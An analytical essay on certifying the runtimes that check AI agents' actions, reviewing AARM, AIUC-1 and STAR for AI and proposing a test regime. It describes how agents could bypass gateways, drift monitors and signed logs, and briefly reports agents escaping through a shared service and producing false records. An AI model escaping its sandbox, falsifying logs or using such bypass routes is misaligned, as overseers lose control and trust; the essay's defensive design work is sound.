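Errico pairs each requirement with a short verification test. A product conforms at the Core level if it meets the first six requirements and at the Extended level if it meets all nine.

| Requirement | What the runtime must do | Verification test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Interception | Check every action before it happens, with no mode that skips the check | Set a rule that denies an action, submit a matching action, and confirm that nothing happens and a denial receipt appears; repeat for deferral |
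| R2 Context | Remember the session's earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data and the user's request | Run a sequence of actions and confirm that the policy engine receives the growing context each time |
| R3 Policy and intent | Judge each action against fixed rules and against the context | Write a policy for each class of action, including ambiguous ones, and check the outcome |
| R4 Five decisions | Allow, deny, modify, send for approval or defer | Write policies that produce each decision and check that the runtime carries it out |
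| R5 Receipts | Sign a record of every action | Generate receipts for four kinds of decision, then check the fields and the signatures |
| R6 Identity | Link each action to the person, service account, agent, session and permissions behind it | Submit actions from different people and sessions and check that the receipts attribute them correctly |
| R7 Drift (Extended) | Measure how far actions have moved from the request | Run sequences that wander off, suddenly and gradually, and check that the runtime reacts |
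| R8 Telemetry (Extended) | Send events to the organisation's security monitoring | Set up the export and check that events arrive in the right format |
| R9 Least privilege (Extended) | Issue credentials that permit only the current operation | Submit a read operation and check that its credential cannot write |

Some of the detail is well thought out. The runtime must treat data of unknown sensitivity as the most sensitive kind, so in the sales task an unlabelled customer table would still trigger the block on outside email. The runtime must also defer an action when a rule depends on information the session doesn't yet have, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. If nobody resolves the deferral in time, the runtime denies the action by default. A session that accumulates too many deferred actions gets refusals from then on, which prevents an agent from overloading the mechanism.

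### What the tests would miss

The R1 test shows that a block works, but not that every action goes through it. Suppose a tester forbids outside email, has the agent try to send a message, and sees a refusal and a receipt. The runtime passes. If the sandbox also has a direct route to the mail server, the agent can still send the customer table, and the test would not have revealed that route. To test for complete mediation, the tester has to start inside the sandbox and try the other ways out.

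The requirement is now stricter than this test. Version 1.0 of the specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), adds that "No action may bypass the control plane" and calls the rule non-negotiable. It refers vendors to a separate testing protocol, where a bypass test would naturally belong.

Other tests have similar gaps. R1 forbids a mode that skips the check, but its test never stops the policy engine to see what the gateway does. The R5 test confirms that a signature is valid, but a runtime can validly sign a false record, like those that agents produced in OpenAI's July incident. Signatures on individual receipts also don't reveal a deleted receipt. A hash chain would, but Errico only recommends one, and for the session's context log rather than the receipts.

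R7 is the most ambitious requirement and probably the hardest to rely on. The suggested measure is

*d*(*r*₀, *aₙ*) = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*aₙ*))

Here *r*₀ is the user's original request and *aₙ* is the current action. An embedding model turns each into a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings should produce arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, so *d* is close to 0 for an action that resembles the request and close to 1 for an unrelated one.

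This could work for the kind of drift Errico describes. A user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, and ends up opening confidential strategy documents. Each step seems reasonable, but the distance from the request should grow with each one.

It would probably do much worse on the leak in the sales task. The user asked for an emailed report, and the leak is a table emailed to another company. Only the address and contents differ, and a new address may barely move the arrow. The specification also sets no threshold, because the right value depends on the deployment. Two products could therefore both pass at the Extended level even if one raised the alarm constantly and the other almost never did.

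### What Core leaves out

Version 1.0 lists eleven threats and requires a conformant system to address all of them. These include intent drift and credentials that grant too much access, but the requirements that address them most directly, R7 and R9, are optional at the Core level. Errico gives the example of a calendar tool with full administrative rights over a company's email and files. A runtime could satisfy R1 to R6 and still give the agent that credential.

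AARM also covers only part of what an agent runtime does. None of its nine requirements concerns the sandbox or obliges the runtime to stop a session on command. Errico's threat model treats the operating system, network and hardware as trusted, which would have included the service through which OpenAI's agents escaped. A buyer could reasonably treat conformance as evidence about the gateway, policy engine, approval step and log, but would need other evidence for isolation.

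Agents working together get little coverage so far. The paper treats the spread of malicious instructions between agents as a threat that AARM only partly addresses. Version 1.0 lists it among its eleven threats, and requirements for coordinating several agents are planned for version 2.0.

### Four places to put the checks

AARM leaves vendors free to choose where the checks happen, and Errico describes four designs.

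A protocol gateway sits on the network between the agent and its tools. Installing it takes little work because the agent only needs a new address for its tools. It covers only tools that use the protocol, so direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands can bypass it. This matters for an agent that writes and runs its own scripts. The gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the application passes it along.

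Instrumentation puts checks inside the agent's program, as code wrapped around each tool call. These checks can read the whole conversation, the agent's memory and sometimes its reasoning. But a bug, a malicious script or a tool that somebody forgot to wrap can call the outside system without going through them.

A kernel monitor runs inside the operating system and inspects every request the agent's processes make to it. Ordinary programs can't avoid this inspection without compromising the kernel.

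The fourth design is for hosted agents such as ChatGPT, where the customer controls neither the code nor the network. The agent's vendor provides a hook that calls the customer's policy service before each action and waits for the answer. The customer has to trust that the vendor has put the hook on every code path that leads to an action.

| Where the checks sit | Errico's rating for resistance to bypass | Context available | Can conform alone? |
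|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | High | Limited | Yes |
| Inside the agent's code | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Kernel | Very high | None | No |
| Hosted agent vendor's platform | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | If the hooks are good enough |

These ratings are judgements, and Errico reports no attacks on working systems to support them. They also differ between AARM's own documents. The paper rates the effort of integrating a kernel monitor as "None", while AARM's documentation on GitHub rates it as "High".

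A monitor inside the agent's code can conform by itself, but a kernel monitor, the design hardest to bypass, can't. Errico's explanation is that a kernel monitor can't determine what an action means. It can detect that a program opened a connection and wrote some bytes, which are usually encrypted, but not that the bytes are an email, who will receive it, or what the user asked for. It could block a known malicious address, but it couldn't apply a rule about sending personal data outside the company.

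That is a good reason to refuse a certificate to kernel monitoring alone, but not to grant one to instrumentation alone, which can interpret the actions that pass through it but misses all others. If R1 allows no bypass, neither design meets the requirement, and neither does a gateway when the agent can reach the network another way. Combining kernel monitoring with a gateway would help a great deal, because the kernel could block every connection except the one to the gateway, and the gateway could evaluate what passes through. Errico recommends layers like these, but a vendor can conform without them.

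The paper isn't consistent about instrumentation either. It recommends blocking tool calls when the checks are unavailable, but it also describes a setting that lets them continue. R1 forbids such a setting, so a product that offers it can't conform, even if no customer turns it on.

### An interview of about an hour

At first Errico judged conformance personally, in half-day calls with each vendor. This became too slow as the queue grew, so an AI agent now conducts the interview in about an hour. Errico designed the agent to be sceptical. If a vendor says it has a control, the agent asks which policy and system provide it and who owns it. Every "yes" needs a screenshot or a document, and the software rejects vague evidence even if the agent accepts it. The working group reviews each submission before anyone signs it off.

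Errico reports that some vendors who thought they were nearly conformant ended up with a list of gaps. This is encouraging, and it fits Patel's experience that vendors' claims often turn out to be wrong when somebody asks for proof. But Errico doesn't say how many gaps the agent finds or misses, and nobody seems to have compared the agent with a human evaluator on the same product.

The vendor connects its own AI client, such as Claude, to a server that supplies the questions and records the answers, so the model conducting the interview runs on the vendor's side. That model also reads documents written by a party that wants to pass, and under AARM's own threat model, external documents should be treated as potentially hostile. The server's checks and the human review have to make up for both weaknesses.

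A larger weakness is that the vendor supplies the evidence. Under AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, the vendor completes the testing protocol, compiles the evidence, runs the product in production with real agents, and then waits up to 14 days for a report. Under these published steps, a reviewer could approve a runtime from screenshots without running it, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator installs the product and attempts the forbidden actions. A screenshot of a refusal is decent evidence that the runtime refused an action once, but very weak evidence that an agent has no other way to take that action.

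The steps mention no fee, so AARM avoids the worst of the incentive problem of vendors paying laboratories. They also set no expiry date and don't tie the result to a version. Errico wants vendors to commit to "ongoing benchmarking", but a buyer can't tell from that commitment whether last week's release still conforms.

AARM does better on openness, at least in principle, because its working group promises to decide conformance and hold its discussions in public. That would be more than Common Criteria schemes offer, but public decisions are of limited use to a buyer who can't also read the evidence behind them.

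### Who has conformed

At the end of April 2026, the AARM registry listed 42 companies, but only Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal had conformed. Claw Times reported that Runlayer had met all nine requirements. The rest were "Aligned", a status that involves no product testing and means only that a company says it is working on the same problem.

The number of Aligned companies had reached 57 by June, according to AARM's *Builder Registry*. Conformance has grown more slowly. When Airia (2026) announced on 3 August that its gateway had conformed, it said fewer than ten platforms worldwide had done so. Airia has a reason to stress how exclusive its certificate is, but the figure is consistent with the April count.

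The two labels are easy to confuse. In June the registry described an Aligned product from Assury as a control plane for "AARM-conformant policy enforcement". Assury might have meant that the product helps customers to conform, but a hurried buyer would probably take the phrase to mean that the product itself was certified. The word "evaluated" gave British banks a similar benefit for the terminals that could be defeated with a paperclip.

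Vendors can overstate what a genuine certificate shows. Airia's announcement says conformance certifies that its gateway "intercepts every agent-initiated action before execution". The word "every" makes this a claim of complete mediation. The claim may be true of Airia's product, but a test in which the gateway denies one matching action can't establish it.

Errico's April announcement also required a conformant company to hold a recognised security certification, and listed SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. SOC 2 Type II is an auditor's report on how a company's security controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certifies the company's system for managing security. All three take money and time, and none covers whether an agent can get around a gateway.

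This requirement would shut out most small open-source projects. Pipelock, for example, is an open-source agent firewall that runs as a single program without a cloud service. It might resist bypass very well, but an informal group of developers has no company for an auditor to examine. The requirement for a production deployment would also shut out a new vendor, which may need the certificate to win its first customers.

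Vanta also has a conflict of interest, because it sells software that helps companies obtain these certifications and gains when another scheme requires them. That doesn't show that Vanta wrote the rule for its own benefit, since many corporate buyers ask for SOC 2 anyway. By June, the five steps in version 1.0 no longer mentioned a security certification, although they still required production use. It isn't clear whether the alliance had dropped the rule or just left it off the list. The rule would be worth dropping, because a small vendor's account of its internal controls is a poor substitute for testing its runtime by attacking it.

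### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 tests a working agent as a whole, including the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while audit firms collect the other evidence. Schellman, one of these firms, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an auditor, says auditors must review the production code, configuration and logs. A third firm, BSI, audits the applicant's policies and operational controls.

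Applicants choose which of their agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data. That is sensible, but a company could instead certify a harmless help-desk agent and mention the certificate in a brochure for a much more powerful one.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks by the alliance's estimate, or four to ten according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds a certificate. A FIPS 140 validation takes far longer. The AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. The standard also changes every quarter, and the revision for the third quarter of 2026 addressed coding agents.

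This timetable suits agents much better than a certificate that lasts for years, but a vendor can still switch models in the three months between tests. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, not the quarterly retests, and advises buyers to ask the vendor for evidence from the most recent retest.

Testing thousands of scenarios is also less conclusive than it sounds. Like the 3,000 clean sessions, the scenarios show little about an attacker who adapts, and they don't directly test whether the runtime has a route around its gateway. The auditors might find such a route when they review the code and configuration, if they know to look for one.

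AIUC's position is the most worrying part. According to the alliance, AIUC's own team helps applicants find and close gaps. AIUC then tests the agent and issues the certificate, so it judges work it helped with, presumably for a fee from the applicant. In the Common Criteria, a government body at least checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. AIUC would have a strong reason to be strict if it insured the agents it certified, because it would then pay for their failures. That would be a better safeguard than a licence that nobody ever revokes, but only for losses the insurance covers. The customers whose details leaked in the sales task might receive none of the money.

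Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 certification would be buyer demand, and expects a new certification's standards to settle as auditors compete and buyers become more careful. Competition could just as easily lower standards if buyers treat all AIUC-1 certificates as equivalent.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs STAR, a registry where cloud companies report on their security. STAR for AI extends it to AI services. At Level 1, a company assesses itself by answering a questionnaire. At Level 2, it needs a third-party certification or attestation.

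Most of the examination concerns how the company is run. The Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, comes with instructions for auditors. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for example, auditors check legal compliance by reviewing contracts, inspecting records of earlier testing and finding out how the company handles violations. These checks can reveal that a company has never thought about a problem, but they would rarely uncover an agent's unguarded route to the mail server.

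A registry listing may provide little information about a runtime. Cloud Security Alliance's *Swarrm AI* (2026) describes a product that records agents' actions as signed receipts, which customers can check offline. The company has been on the registry since 8 August with a completed questionnaire. According to its description, the product is designed not to keep the raw details that agents pass to their tools. That protects privacy, but AARM requires receipts to include those details because an investigator may need to know which address received the customer table. A product could therefore be listed in the alliance's registry and still have trouble meeting AARM, the alliance's other standard.

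The Cloud Security Alliance has started to connect AARM with STAR. Its paper *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* matches AARM's components to areas of the AI Controls Matrix. Auditors could eventually use an AARM result as evidence for STAR, though that evidence would have the same gaps as AARM's tests.

| | AARM | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary? | The vendor | The applicant, during scoping | The company |
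| What does anyone examine? | The vendor's evidence for six or nine requirements | The agent under attack, plus code, settings, logs and policies | Level 1: the company's own answers. Level 2: an outside audit |
| Who pays? | No fee in the published steps | Presumably the applicant | The company, for any outside audit |
| How long does it last? | No published limit | 12 months, with tests every three | At Level 2, depends on the certificate or attestation |
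| What can a buyer see? | The company's status in the registry | The certificate; retest results on request | The registry entry and questionnaire |

Under each of these schemes, the applicant decides where to draw the boundary. None has an equivalent of a Protection Profile with exact conformance, which would force competing runtimes to submit the same parts. AARM comes closest because its requirements are the same for everyone, but a gateway and a piece of instrumentation can both meet them while leaving different routes open.

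The organisations behind these schemes are also not fully independent of one another. The alliance owns AARM and STAR, and Sensiba names it among the organisations that helped to develop AIUC-1. A product with all three marks would still have passed different kinds of examination.

### What the US government has begun

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that ran the hijacking tests. The initiative set out to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents and support research on their security and identity. Its initial plans did not include a certificate. It could still matter a great deal for certification, because laboratories need agreed requirements to test against, and NIST already helps run the FIPS 140 programme.

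On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter in November. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

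These audits concern the companies' internal controls, so they won't certify a runtime that somebody else sells or installs. They could cover the kind of misconfiguration that left Anthropic's test sandboxes connected to the internet, if the minimum standards for those controls address it. Those standards are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

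## What a runtime regime should test, and when

A regime that closed the gaps in AARM, AIUC-1 and STAR for AI could combine eight parts. Other schemes have tried most of them in some form, but nobody seems to have combined them or used them on an agent runtime.

| Part | Failure it answers | Tried elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum boundary | Microsoft left e-mail and web services out of the Windows 2000 evaluation | Yes, in US Protection Profiles |
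| Default configuration as shipped | Many administrators never put a product into its certified mode | Partly, in Certified Kubernetes |
| Public suite, mostly of negative tests | AARM's reviewers can rely on a vendor's screenshots | Yes, in US evaluations, though people run most of the tests |
| Private tests that change | High-security locks met their standard but opened to bumping | Partly: NIST's ACVP server chooses the inputs for algorithm tests |
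| Automatic tests on every release | Certificates arrive after newer versions | Partly, in Certified Kubernetes |
| Configuration attestation | Anthropic's test sandboxes had an open internet connection | Status commands, yes; signed statements tied to a certificate, no |
| Adversarial examination that expires | Evaluators missed ROCA and TPM-Fail | Examinations, yes; expiry tied to a named attacker, no |
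| Certificate showing depth by requirement | Buyers can't see which requirements had thorough tests | No |

### How Certified Kubernetes works

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a group of computers. Many companies sell or host their own versions, and customers want an application that works on one to work on the others. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes, publishes conformance tests that each vendor runs on its own product.

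Cozystack's *Kubernetes Conformance* describes a recent run in which a product passed all 441 tests in two hours. A vendor may not skip any of them. Under CNCF's instructions, the vendor then submits the log, a machine-readable list of results, a product description and directions for repeating the run. Software checks that the results include every required test and that each one passed. A person also reviews the submission, and vendors can expect a reply within three working days. The same process covers both software that customers install and platforms that the vendor hosts, which would suit agent runtimes.

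No laboratory repeats the run, so a vendor could submit a false log. The main protection is that CNCF's terms require vendors to let customers run the tests themselves. If a customer's run fails, the vendor has 30 days from official notice to fix the fault and pass again, or it loses the right to use the certification mark. That right also lapses after about a year unless the vendor keeps up with new versions of Kubernetes.

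The Certified Kubernetes programme started with 32 products (Linux Foundation, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program with 32 Conformant Distributions*) and had certified more than 100 by 2025 (CNCF, *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments*). Vendors have a strong reason to take part, because only certified products may combine the Kubernetes name with the vendor's own brand.

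In February 2018 the tests covered only 11% of the API endpoints (53 of 481), the addresses other programs use to give Kubernetes commands. Woodbine, Kleinhans and Heywood (2022) report that coverage had passed 94% by version 1.25, so an early certificate meant much less than a later one. These figures measure participation and coverage. There seems to be no independent count of how often applications move between certified products without trouble.

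### Why security is harder to test

An interoperability test checks that a listed function works. If the function is broken, an application stops and somebody complains, whereas a missing security check lets data leak without disrupting the application.

Kubernetes' rules for its own tests suit interoperability much better than security. Kubernetes' *Conformance Tests* limits the suite to features that every product must have, which leaves out optional ones such as policy enforcement. It also discourages tests that check the stated reason for a result, because the wording may change between versions. A security suite has to test enforcement above all, and it has to check the reason for each refusal, because a refusal for the wrong reason shouldn't count as a pass.

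The ordinary suite can miss failures to enforce network policies, the rules about which programs in a cluster may connect to each other. Kubernetes leaves enforcement to a network plug-in, and when volunteers built a separate test for the policies, some plug-ins ignored them altogether. Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes that test. Each of nine small programs tries to connect to all nine, itself included, for a total of 81 attempts. With no policy in place, all 81 should succeed. The tester then adds or changes policies, tries all 81 again and compares the results with a table of expected ones.

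With one plug-in, 27 of the 81 connections stayed blocked after the tester deleted every policy. A later tool, Cyclonus, generated 112 test cases and found problems in almost every plug-in its developers tried.

CNCF also paid for an adversarial audit after the conformance programme had begun. Four engineers spent 12 person-weeks on one version in spring 2019, according to Trail of Bits' *Kubernetes Product Assessment*. The findings in CNCF's *Open Sourcing the Kubernetes Security Audit* (2019) include policies that might not take effect, insecure TLS by default, and credentials exposed in the settings and commands that start programs. A version could have any of these flaws and still pass the conformance suite.

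CNCF has since applied the same model to AI platforms. The number of certified platforms rose from 18 in November 2025 to 31 in March 2026. CNCF (2026) describes sandboxes in which agents can work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". Vendors were still assessing themselves at that point, and automated tests were only planned, so the evidence fell well short of the claim. The programme also certifies only the platform, not the applications that run on it. Kubernetes' *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (2026) noted in October that nothing comparable existed for applications, which will often include agent runtimes.

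### A boundary that vendors cannot shrink

The boundary should contain everything that controls or records what an agent does: the sandbox, tool gateway, policy engine, credential store, approval step, log and stop control. It should also contain any service that several sandboxes share, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one in July 2026. The model stays outside the boundary, so each claim has to hold whatever the model does.

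A vendor that relies on another company's component, such as a cloud provider's credential store, would submit the combination it recommends to customers, and the certificate would name both products. The vendor probably couldn't supply design documents for the cloud service, but the tester could run many of the negative tests without them, such as trying to get a stored credential from inside the sandbox.

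This would exclude a company that sells only a gateway, unless it partnered with a sandbox maker, and some good small products would suffer. But a certificate for the gateway alone could lead buyers to assume that the agent had no way out except through it.

Agents that write and run their own scripts need more tests than agents with a fixed list of tools. CNCF's terms allow for "profiles", which are groups of extra tests for extra functions. A runtime scheme could use a profile for agents that run code, and the certificate would show which kind of agent the laboratory had tested.

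### The configuration that customers receive

The laboratory should test the runtime with every enforcement setting at its default, so that a vendor can't pass in a strict mode that customers rarely turn on. Certified Kubernetes comes fairly close to this because its tests can't depend on certain optional add-ons, but as a result it doesn't test optional security features at all. A runtime scheme would test them, so vendors would have to ship them switched on.

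Customers still have to enter their own tools, users and addresses. The certificate should therefore list which settings they may change freely, such as the addresses that count as internal, and which changes would leave the product uncertified, such as letting actions continue when the policy engine is down. Strict defaults will annoy some customers, who may turn them off. Configuration attestation wouldn't prevent that, but it would let an auditor see it.

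### Public tests built around refusals

Every negative test needs a control, like the 81 open connections in the network test. To test the block on outside email in the sales task, the tester first sends a dummy customer table to an outside address with the rule off and confirms that it arrives. The tester then turns the rule on and sends the table again. Nothing should arrive, and the log should contain the standard code for that rule. Finally, the tester turns the rule off again and checks that a third message gets through.

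This deals with most of the difficulty Patel describes in proving a refusal. If the mail server had crashed before the second message, the third would probably fail too. The standard codes would also avoid Kubernetes' problem with changing messages, because vendors could reword an explanation without changing the code.

To test for complete mediation, the tester tries to connect from each place where an agent's code can start to each destination it shouldn't reach directly. Four starting points (a script, a process that the script launches, a package installer and a tool plug-in) and six destinations (a mail server, a database, the credential store, another session, the host's files and a shared service) make 24 attempts. The tester repeats them with the policy engine stopped and again after a restart, for a total of 72. As a control, the tester makes the same connection from outside the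 sandbox, where it should succeed.

Some tests have to be positive, because a runtime that refused every action would pass all the negative ones. In the sales task, the ordinary summary must still reach the leadership team. Perhaps it would be enough for a fifth of the suite to be positive tests, though nobody has worked out the right share for runtimes.

The suite can also test a runtime's caution without determining what the user wanted. Errico gives the example of an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. A laboratory can't decide whether that is legitimate, but it can give the runtime a rule that requires a maintenance ticket, withhold the ticket and check that the runtime waits.

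### Private tests that change

If the test suite is public, the vendor knows which addresses, file names and commands the tester will use, and a runtime could pass by blocking those and little else. The laboratory should keep a second, private set of tests that check the same published requirements in other ways. If the public test sends the customer table as an attachment, a private one might split it across ten messages or hide it in file names.

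Each private test would have to follow from a published requirement, so that no vendor fails for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about. A vendor whose product fails a private test would receive the test to help it fix the fault, and the laboratory would then write a replacement. Private tests could move into the public suite after a few months.

The gap between the public and private pass rates would also be informative. If a runtime passes all 500 public tests but only 80 of 100 private ones, its developers have probably fixed the specific cases in the public tests and not the underlying faults. If it passes 99 of the private tests, the remaining failure looks more like an ordinary bug.

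Private tests have less of a track record than the public suite. CAISI's experiments with new attacks on an unchanged model show why changing the tests matters, but not whether a laboratory can keep writing good private tests year after year.

### Every release and every installation

The vendor's build system would run the public suite on each release and send the results to the laboratory, which would run the private tests on its own system. Both systems would record a cryptographic hash of the program, so anyone could check that they had tested the same file customers download.

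Certified Kubernetes doesn't go this far. Vendors submit results for each version of Kubernetes, but they can change their own product without retesting it unless somebody reports that it may no longer conform. No one yet knows whether a certification scheme could keep up with a release every two weeks. Unreliable tests might prevent it, though computing time probably won't. A test that fails at random holds up good releases. Kubernetes accepts a new test only after it has run consistently for at least two weeks, and a runtime scheme could copy that rule.

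Each customer's installation would also issue a configuration attestation that monitoring software could compare with the certificate. The attestation should cover the version, settings, network routes, registered tools and model.

Customers should also be able to run the tests, because an attestation may omit a route that nobody thought to list. Stopping the policy engine on a live system would interrupt people's work, so customers would need a subset of tests that doesn't disrupt live systems. Similarly, Kubernetes' testing tool may skip disruptive tests unless the user asks for a full certification run.

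### An examination by attackers

Automatic tests check for failures that somebody has already thought of, so the adversarial examination should have no list of steps. A small team would get the runtime, its manuals, a fixed amount of time, and AI agents built on the strongest models on the market. The team should run many sessions at once, since OpenAI's agents achieved things together that they couldn't have done alone.

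The result would list the number of people and hours, the models, and whether the team had the source code. It would expire when the next examination was due. Any route the team found would become a private test after the vendor fixed it, and later a public one, so each examination would improve the automatic suite.

The Kubernetes audit is a good precedent for how to examine a runtime, but not for how to decide when the results expire. The engineers examined version 1.13.4 and did not state in their report when users should stop relying on the findings.

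### A certificate with a line for each requirement

Patel's complaint about current certificates is that they reduce everything the evaluators learned to a single word, "certified". A runtime certificate could instead be a data file with a line for each requirement. For an invented coding-agent runtime on its fourth release, in February 2027, part of it might look like this:

| Requirement | Deepest examination so far | Release examined | Valid until |
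|---|---|---|---|
| No route around the gateway | Four attackers for three weeks; no route found | 1 | 3 May 2027, or a change to the core |
| Agent never sees a credential | Private tests | 4 | Next release |
| Refusal when the policy engine stops | Private tests | 4 | Next release |
| Approver sees the exact action | Public tests only | 4 | Next release |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Not certified | None | None |

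A buyer could see at once that nobody has seriously attacked the approval step. The file should also list the product's libraries, which Patel recommends vendors disclose before evaluation. Customers' software could then check those libraries daily for newly published flaws.

CNCF takes the opposite approach and forbids vendors to suggest that one product is "more certified" than another. That rule has some merit, because vendors would surely advertise their best line and leave out the rest, and a busy purchaser may not open the file. Large buyers would help by writing minimum lines into their contracts, so that software could reject products that fall short.

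### A coding-agent runtime over one year

Suppose a company sells a runtime for agents that write software, and releases a new version every 14 days. The comparison uses a year of 364 days, or 26 releases, and these assumptions:

- Customers install every release on the day it comes out and keep the certified settings.
- Under the traditional approach, a laboratory takes twelve months to evaluate release 1, and the certificate covers no other version.
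- Under the new approach, the automatic tests start on release day and take one day, including the private tests.
- Two releases fail. Release 9 adds a web browser that connects without going through the gateway, and release 18 lets actions continue when the policy engine times out. In each case a corrected version passes four days after the original release.
- A new adversarial examination starts every 13 weeks. Four people attack the current release for three weeks and spend another week on the report.
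- The core, meaning the code inside the minimum boundary, changes once a quarter. Other releases change only features outside it, such as the editor. An adversarial result carries over to later releases as long as the core stays the same.

Under the traditional approach, the certificate for release 1 arrives as release 27 comes out. Customers ran release 1 for only two weeks, long before it was certified, so they spent none of the year on a certified version. A cautious customer could go back to release 1 and stay certified throughout the second year, but would start that year 26 releases behind and finish it 52 behind.

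Under the new approach, customers are uncertified for one day after each of 24 releases and for four days after the other two:

24 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 32 days

On 332 of the 364 days, or 91%, they therefore run a version that has passed the automatic tests. A customer that waited for each pass before installing would always run a certified version, but would get most patches a day late.

The result depends mainly on how long certification takes compared with the time between releases. Leaving failures aside,

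certified share = 1 − (days to certify ÷ days between releases)

If certification takes longer than the gap between releases, the share is zero. With a one-day test it is 93%. With the three working days that Certified Kubernetes vendors can expect to wait, it would be about 79%, and a week of human review would cut it to 50%.

The adversarial examination is much harder to keep current. By the time the team reports, two newer versions have come out, so customers never run the exact version it attacked. At best, they run a version with the same core. If the vendor changes the core only on the day an examination starts, the new core has no result for four weeks and then a valid one for nine, so customers are covered for 69% of the year. If the vendor instead changes the core during the four weeks after each examination starts, every result is out of date when it arrives, and customers are never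 covered.

| Share of the year in which customers run | Twelve-month evaluation | Per-release tests and quarterly examinations |
|---|---|---|
| A version that has passed the certification tests | 0% | 91% |
| The exact version that attackers examined | 0% | 0% |
| A core that attackers examined | 0% | 0% to 69%, depending on timing |

Vendors would have good reason to keep the core small and change it rarely, which would also make it easier to analyse. They shouldn't delay an urgent fix to protect the schedule. The certificate would show a patched core as tested but not yet attacked, and most customers should prefer that to a known flaw.

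Each examination takes 16 person-weeks, including the report, so four a year would cost $640,000 at an assumed $10,000 a person-week. That is about two and a half times the $250,000 average for a Common Criteria certification over its whole life. One full examination a year and three shorter ones, each taking four person-weeks and covering only what had changed, would cut the annual cost to $280,000. Many small vendors still couldn't afford that without help.

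### Objections to the design

Vendors will build to the tests. For most of the public suite, buyers want them to, because a vendor that fixes a gateway flaw to pass a test also fixes it for customers. The danger is that a runtime could detect a test and behave better while the test runs. Private tests make this harder, as do customers who run the suite on their own servers with their own addresses.

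A public suite also gives attackers a list of attacks to try. Certified products already block most of them, so the risk falls mainly on uncertified products and customers who haven't updated. But the laboratory should keep a test for a newly discovered hole private until customers have had time to install the fix. The record of open testing is fairly encouraging. Cyclonus' developers published their tool, and by the time the results came out, two of the plug-in projects had already fixed every problem it found in them.

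Untested routes are harder to address. Kubernetes measures its test coverage, and an automatic check by a tool called APISnoop fails if a release adds a stable endpoint without a conformance test. Fahlandt (2025), in *Are missing conformence tests for endpoints release blocking*, still reported three untested endpoints in version 1.32. Those endpoints were at least on a published list, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that nobody had listed as a route.

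A runtime scheme could improve on this by having a monitor in the operating system's kernel build the list. The monitor would record every file, address and service that code in the sandbox can reach, and the release would fail if any of them had no test. This would probably have drawn attention to the shared service, though not to the unknown flaw inside it.

Sequences are harder to test because their number grows quickly with length. With 30 kinds of action there are 900 possible pairs, which a machine testing one sequence a second could finish in 15 minutes. The 27,000 sequences of three would take seven and a half hours, and the 810,000 sequences of four would take more than nine days. The suite could cover every pair and perhaps every sequence of three. Beyond that, the laboratory has to sample, and the certificate should claim only that the testers found no route.

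Changing the model doesn't affect the results of the automatic tests, which use scripts in place of a model. It can undermine the adversarial result, because a newer model may be a better attacker than any the examiners used. Monitoring software could compare the model named in the attestation with those named on the certificate, and mark the adversarial result as out of date if the new model is clearly stronger.

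That rule would need an agreed measure of "stronger", and any benchmark would measure it only roughly. New models are also released so often that the warning might be in effect for much of the year. An AI company that runs an unreleased model would have to arrange its own examination, unless it gave the laboratory access to that model.

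## Who should run a runtime regime, and what should follow a failure

A runtime regime needs someone to choose the examiners, pay them, and act when a certified runtime fails. Under the Common Criteria, vendors choose and pay the laboratories that examine their products, and governments are supposed to act on failures, but the scheme's critics knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Browser makers have been much tougher on the companies that vouch for websites, and parts of their method would suit agent runtimes.

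### Choosing and paying the examiners

| Arrangement | What it costs | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays | Little public money, but weaker scrutiny | Hardly anyone in the industry |
| Random assignment, paid from a common fund | A levy on vendors, plus repeat checks | Large vendors, and laboratories with loyal clients |
| A government laboratory | Public salaries, and probably a queue | Budget officials, commercial laboratories and vendors in a hurry |
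| Insurers | Higher premiums | Insurers without claims data, and vendors that expect to fail |

A recent American case suggests that government review doesn't make up for letting vendors choose their own assessors. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, has each provider hire its own assessor. The news organisation ProPublica reports that Microsoft hired Coalfire and then Kratos to assess GCC High, a cloud suite for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product properly. ProPublica later reported that two assessors recommended it anyway. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it cooperated with the auditors.

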